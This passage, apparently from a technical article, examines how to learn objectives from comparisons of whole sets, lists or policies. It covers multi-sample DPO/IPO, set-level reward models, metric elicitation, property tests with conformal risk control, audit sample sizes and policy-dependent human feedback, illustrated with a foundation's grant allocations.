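A foundation's board members might agree on which of two lists of 100 grants is better but be unable to say how much merit they would give up for regional balance. A developer would then have to learn the objective from the board's judgments of whole lists or whole policies.

### Training on comparisons of sets

Wang and colleagues, whose random-digit example showed that a judge can prefer a mixed set without preferring any single digit, adapted two training methods to comparisons of sets. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Turned round, that formula gives each response an implied reward of $\beta h(y)$ plus a constant for the prompt, where

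$$h(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The multi-sample version, mDPO, averages $h$ over each set. If $\bar h_w$ is the average for the preferred set and $\bar h_l$ the average for the rejected one, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{mDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar h_w - \bar h_l)\big).$$

The second method, mIPO, builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap instead of widening it without limit:

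$$L_{\mathrm{mIPO}} = \Big(\bar h_w - \bar h_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

The developer chooses $\tau$. Averages over small sets are noisy, and squaring turns that noise into bias, so mIPO also subtracts an estimate of the bias.

In the first experiment, a Llama model with eight billion parameters was trained to pick random whole numbers, using about 3,000 pairs of number sets. The preferred set in each pair came from a uniform distribution and the rejected set from an uneven one. On 100 test prompts, mIPO produced a more even distribution than IPO 95% of the time, and mDPO produced a more even one than DPO 80% of the time.

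Part of mIPO's advantage may come from the bias correction. With one response on each side, the expected IPO loss equals the squared term above plus the variance of $h$ within each set. That variance term penalises the policy for making some numbers more likely and others less likely, which it must do to correct a skew.

A second experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to draw people in various occupations. The preferred sets had six images covering two genders and three races, and the rejected sets came from the original model. The table gives a diversity index on occupations not used in training. An even split would score 0.5 for gender and 0.67 for race.

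| | Original | Supervised training | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.110 | 0.318 | 0.283 | 0.353 |
| Race | 0.124 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.516 |

Most of the gain came from the balanced training images, since supervised training on them did nearly as well. A 77–23 split would give a gender index of 0.353. In a third experiment, on short stories, set comparisons also brought the mix of genres closer to uniform.

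Wang and colleagues knew which set was better because they had built one to be better, and no person compared two sets in any of these experiments. In a separate test of general response quality, they asked GPT-4o to label the sets, and comparing sets worked no better than comparing single responses. Comparing sets helped only when the labels were noisy, because averaging over several responses cancels some of the noise.

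### Why the implied score can't favour variety

The policy draws the members of a set independently, so the probability of the set is the product of their probabilities. The logarithm of this product is a sum, which Wang and colleagues divide by the size of the set. The implied reward of a set is therefore an average with one term for each response.

Let $u(N)$ and $u(S)$ be the terms for a northern and a southern pick. An all-northern set scores $u(N)$, an all-southern set scores $u(S)$, and an even set scores halfway between them. Suppose judges prefer the even set to each one-sided set 90% of the time. To match that rate under Bradley–Terry, the even set would have to score 2.2 points above both, which is impossible because its score is halfway between theirs. If the two comparisons are equally common, the best fit is $u(N)=u(S)$, so the policy keeps the reference model's shares of northern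 and southern picks, however skewed.

The image experiment avoided this problem because the rejected sets all leaned the same way. Women were more common in the preferred sets than in the rejected ones, so a bonus for each image of a woman explained the labels. But a bonus of this kind doesn't know when to stop. Suppose the preferred sets are 50% northern, and the rejected sets and the reference model are both 70% northern. Then mIPO aims for

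$$0.2\,\big(h(S) - h(N)\big) = \frac{1}{2\tau}.$$

The policy reaches an even split only if $\tau$ is about 2.95. If $\tau$ is 1, it picks the South 84% of the time. If the even set always wins, mDPO's loss keeps falling until the policy always picks the South.

The derivation wrongly assumes that the policy can choose any distribution over sets. Suppose there are two ties and a large reward for giving each region one win. The best distribution over pairs almost always does this, but a policy that decides the ties independently, without knowing which is which, can do it at most half the time. Set comparisons can therefore teach a preference for more or less of something, such as more women or fewer 7s, but this loss can't represent a preference for balance.

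### Learning a score for a whole set

A reward model that reads all the members together doesn't have this limit. In *RecoAtlas*, Aouali, Vasile and colleagues (2026) trained one for shopping. A request such as "I want to become a guitarist" calls for a guitar, a tuner and a case, not several good guitars. The policy writes the whole list as one response, so its choices can depend on one another. The reward model then gives the list a single score.

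Each training example began with three to seven products that one customer had bought or rated highly within a week. GPT-5.6 checked that the products served a common purpose and wrote a matching request. The reward model then learned from a Bradley–Terry-style loss to score the real list above a corrupted list or a real list paired with the wrong request. Comparisons involving the wrong request span two prompts, so they also give some information about the per-prompt constants that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined.

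The team used this reward to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured the share of the customer's actual products that the model recovered. For comparison, they also trained using that share itself as the reward.

| Training reward | H&M clothing | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11% | 6.07% |
| Share of products recovered | 1.30% | 10.40% |
| Learned score for the list | 1.95% | 9.00% |

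The learned score did better where exact matches were rare, presumably because it could still rank a fairly good list above a bad one when neither contained a match. It did worse where matches were common enough to learn from. The reward model could have detected many corrupted lists by finding one product that didn't belong, so these results don't show that it learned how products work together.

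A foundation could copy the recipe by treating its past lists of grants as good examples and making bad ones by swapping grants between regions. This would get around the shortage of examples, since one good list can produce thousands of bad ones. But whoever designed the swaps would decide what counts as unfair, and only the few original lists would reflect the board's judgment.

### Comparing whole classifiers

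Metric elicitation is meant for a foundation that can't say whether F1, F2 or something else is the right metric. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues infer the metric by asking someone to choose between classifiers (*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, 2019). A confusion matrix summarises each classifier, so the person is choosing between two sets of error counts.

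In the simplest case, the person's hidden metric is $a\,TN + (1-a)\,TP$, where $TP$ is the share of applications that are good and funded, and $TN$ is the share that are bad and declined. The best rule is to fund every application whose chance of being good is at least $a$, so we can find the metric by finding the cut-off whose results the person likes best.

As the cut-off rises, the metric climbs to a single peak and then falls, so a form of binary search can find the peak. The algorithm takes five evenly spaced cut-offs, obtains the four comparisons between neighbours and keeps the half of the range that must contain the peak.

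Suppose the applications' chances of being good are spread evenly from 0 to 1, there is no budget limit, and the board's hidden $a$ is 0.3. One early comparison, per 1,000 applications, would be between these two rows:

| Cut-off | Good, funded | Bad, funded | Good, declined | Bad, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 469 | 281 | 31 | 219 |
| 0.50 | 375 | 125 | 125 | 375 |

The lower cut-off funds 94 more good projects and 156 more bad ones. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the board prefers this cut-off, so the search drops the range above 0.5. After five rounds and 20 comparisons, the estimate is 0.297.

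Each halving of the range takes four comparisons, so the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the precision. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. For ratios such as F1, their method searches once for the best classifier and once for the worst, then works out the formula without further comparisons. In simulations, it recovered simple weighted metrics almost exactly. Ratios were harder to recover on real data. For one metric with numerator weights of 0.60 and 0.40, the method returned 0.16 and 0.84, although the recovered metric's values stayed roughly proportional to the true ones.

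Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extend the search to metrics of the form

$$(1-\lambda)\,(\text{weighted error rates}) + \lambda\,(\text{weighted gaps between groups}).$$

The gaps are absolute differences, which make the metric nonlinear. The method therefore uses questions for which the sign of each gap is known. It starts with classifiers that have the same error rates in every group, so only the weights on errors matter. It then applies a trivial rule, such as funding everyone, to some groups and varies the rule for the rest to find the weights on the gaps. A final search finds $\lambda$.

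The number of questions grows with the number of pairs of groups. At the precision of the paper's experiments, its formulas give about 550 comparisons for two groups and 3,600 for five, if every round halves the range. A looser tolerance would reduce these numbers, but a board could hardly answer even 200 such questions with care. Many would also be about policies nobody would adopt, such as funding every southern applicant regardless of their applications. Simulated judges answered all the questions in the experiments, so these problems didn't arise.

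### Can people compare error rates?

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, built the first working version for human users. Ten people compared charts of results from pairs of cancer-screening systems and chose the system they would want their doctor to use. After the search had found each person's metric, the researchers tested it on 15 random comparisons. The metrics matched people's choices 73% to 100% of the time, and more than 85% of the time for nine of the ten people.

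It is hard to know how impressive this is, because Ali and colleagues had no baseline to compare it with, and random pairs of systems may often differ so much that any metric that heavily penalizes missed cancers would predict the choice. The interviews are better evidence for the approach. All ten participants knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two systems than to name a ratio.

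The metrics varied widely. One participant's choices implied that correctly detecting a cancer was worth 1.8 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy patient, while two others' choices implied that it was worth 31 times as much. A foundation that elicited a metric from each board member would still have to decide which one to use.

The hardest comparisons also come last in the search. In the grant example, the final round includes a choice between two policies that differ by five good projects and 11 bad ones per 1,000 applications. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for this by assuming that answers may be wrong whenever two classifiers' values differ by less than some amount $\epsilon$. The resulting error in the metric grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A board that can't notice a difference of 0.005 could easily misplace its cut-off by 0.1, though that error would reduce the value by only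 0.005.

Metric elicitation also needs someone to choose the counts in advance. If the board cares about two near-identical applications getting different decisions, but the chart shows only how many good and bad projects were funded, no sequence of choices will reveal that concern. The metric can be a more flexible function of the chosen counts. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) covers quadratic metrics, which include squared distances from a target.

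An exact formula for the metric may not be necessary. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, points out that many training algorithms need only a linear approximation of the metric near the current classifier. That approximation is the slope that a policy-dependent reward requires. Comparisons between slightly different policies could in principle supply it in each round, but the thesis tested this with a program that returned exact values instead of a person who gave preferences. People also find small policy changes the hardest to compare.

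### Tests that a policy must pass

Some standards are easier to test than to score. To check "admit all late applications or reject all, but always the same", an auditor can draw two late applications at random and fail the policy if it treats them differently. A consistent policy always passes, whichever rule it follows. A policy that admits 60% of late applications at random fails on 48% of pairs, so ten pairs give the auditor a 99.9% chance of catching it. If a policy breaks its own rule in 1% of cases, the auditor needs about 150 pairs for a 95% chance.

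Property testing, a branch of computer science, studies checks of this kind, which use a few random queries to tell whether a large object has a property or is far from having it. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) uses them to adjust a finished model without retraining it. Suppose a foundation wants the estimated chance of success never to fall when an applicant has more relevant experience. The method widens each estimate into a range, then compares pairs of cases that differ only in experience. A pair counts as a failure if the more experienced applicant's whole range lies below the other's.

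Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of failures among $n$ such tests when the ranges have width $\lambda$. Conformal risk control, a statistical method for setting such widths, picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n\,\hat R(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

This keeps the expected failure rate on a new test at or below $\alpha$. If a seriously non-compliant set of ranges fails a test with probability at least $\rho$, the chance of getting such a set is at most $\alpha/\rho$. For $\alpha=0.05$ and $\rho=0.2$, the bound is 25%. Combining ten tests into one raises $\rho$ to 0.89 and lowers the bound to 5.6%, but leaves a tenth as many tests for setting the width.

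On power plant data, where predicted output should fall as exhaust vacuum rises, an ordinary model failed 75% of the tests. With $\alpha=0.05$, the adjusted model failed 5%. The adjustment raised mean squared error from 10.2 to 11.4, measured after the team turned the ranges back into single predictions. A model trained from the start to obey the rule had an error of 16.2.

The guarantee applies to the ranges, and wide enough ranges will pass any test of this kind. For a yes-or-no decision, an answer of "either" would be the equivalent of a wide range, and a foundation could treat it as a referral to a human reader. The policy would then be consistent partly because human readers were deciding the difficult cases.

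### Choosing a response as a policy

A developer can also put the policy-level view into the instructions for judging a single response. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which sets out values and priorities for Claude models, asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and consider which way of responding would be best overall. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses.

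Despite its wording, this standard is decomposable as long as the mix of senders is fixed. If $P(t \mid x)$ is the share of people of type $t$ among those who send message $x$, the score is

$$s(x,y) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, v(x,y,t),$$

where $v$ is the value of giving response $y$ to that type of person. Suppose some applicants write that a flood destroyed their accounts, and 95% of them are honest. If waiving the requirement gains one unit for each honest applicant and loses ten for each dishonest one, the average is $0.95 - 0.5 = 0.45$, and the model should waive it for everyone who sends that message. If each dishonest applicant costs 30 units, the average is −0.55, and it should waive it for nobody.

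A judge can apply this standard to one message at a time, given a good estimate of who sends it. The instruction corrects a fault in per-example judgment, where the judge pictures one sender and forgets the rest. But it doesn't help with regional shares or with using the same convention across differently worded messages.

The standard also stops being decomposable if people respond to the policy. Once applicants learn that the foundation accepts the flood story, the dishonest share might rise to 20%. Waiving the requirement would then lose 1.2 units on average, even at the lower cost of fraud. The right score for a waiver therefore depends on how often the policy grants one, which a judge can't see from a single message.

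### What one verdict costs

Checking a policy for a gap between groups takes many cases. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between two regions' funding rates, in a test at the 5% significance level, when both rates are near 50%. The number of applications required from each region is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570.$$

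A single judgment about one policy takes about 3,140 applications across the two regions. Detecting a one-point gap takes 25 times as many.

If a foundation receives 500 applications from each of two regions and funds about half of them, it can reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or more between the regions' funding rates. If it funds about 10%, the minimum is about five points, so it could easily miss the difference between funding 8% of applications from one region and 12% from the other.

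Comparing two policies is even harder because each policy's gap has its own sampling error. An auditor would need about 12,560 decisions to detect that one policy's gap is five points smaller than the other's, if each policy were run on separate applications. Running both policies on the same applications reduces this number because the decisions on which they agree cancel out.

These figures are numbers of decisions, and most of those decisions needn't involve a person. A program can run the policy on old applications overnight and count the grants by region. Metric elicitation can reuse one labelled set for every cut-off, so its 20 comparisons don't require 20 audits. The work becomes impractical when someone has to read the cases to reach a verdict. At five minutes each, 3,140 applications take 262 hours. The pair test for late applications takes much less work because it checks for a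 violation that should never happen, whereas some gap between regions will always arise by chance.

### Feedback that already depends on the policy

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that when people can watch a learner, their judgment of what it does depends on how it usually behaves. Standard reward modelling assumes no such dependence. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 (harsh punishment) to 50 (strong praise).

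Every dog took the same route in its third and last run, avoiding the green squares but going a longer way than necessary. The dogs behaved differently only in the first two runs. The table gives the ratings for the first step of the last run.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the same longer route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
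| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. A reward model trained on equal numbers of ratings from the first two rows would give the step a reward of about −4, which matches neither group's opinion.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback resembles the advantage function, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the policy currently does. If so, praise for a good action fades as the learner adopts it, because the action is no longer better than the average. A reward model trained on the later, weaker praise as if it were a fixed score will underestimate the action's value. Their algorithm, COACH, instead uses each rating directly as an advantage, and they used it to train a robot to perform five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019)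 extends COACH to deep neural networks.

The ratings fit this theory only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual route does no better or worse than its average, so its step should have scored about zero, but it got −18.3. The experiment shows that people's ratings depend on the policy, but not that they follow this formula.

This kind of dependence is harmless when comparing two responses to the same prompt, because the policy's average value is the same for both and cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula along with the other constants. The average does not cancel in absolute ratings, so the dependence can distort them.

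A different kind of dependence would remain after the subtraction. If judges knew that the North had won 70% of recent ties, they might prefer the southern applicant in the next one, and prefer the northern applicant once the North's share had fallen to 40%. Proportional allocation needs preferences that change in this way. A reward model that isn't given the shares would average these preferences into one fixed score. If most of the judgments came from a period when the North was ahead, the model might learn to favour the South and continue to do so long after the South had taken the lead.

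The remedy would be to give the current shares to both the judges and the reward model. The model could then learn one fixed function of the application, the decision and the record so far, and its scores would change as the policy did. During data collection, judges would have to see many different records, including lopsided ones that the finished policy should never produce. They would also have to react to the figures in fairly similar ways. The dog experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would, since ratings for the same step varied widely even among people who had watched the same behaviour.
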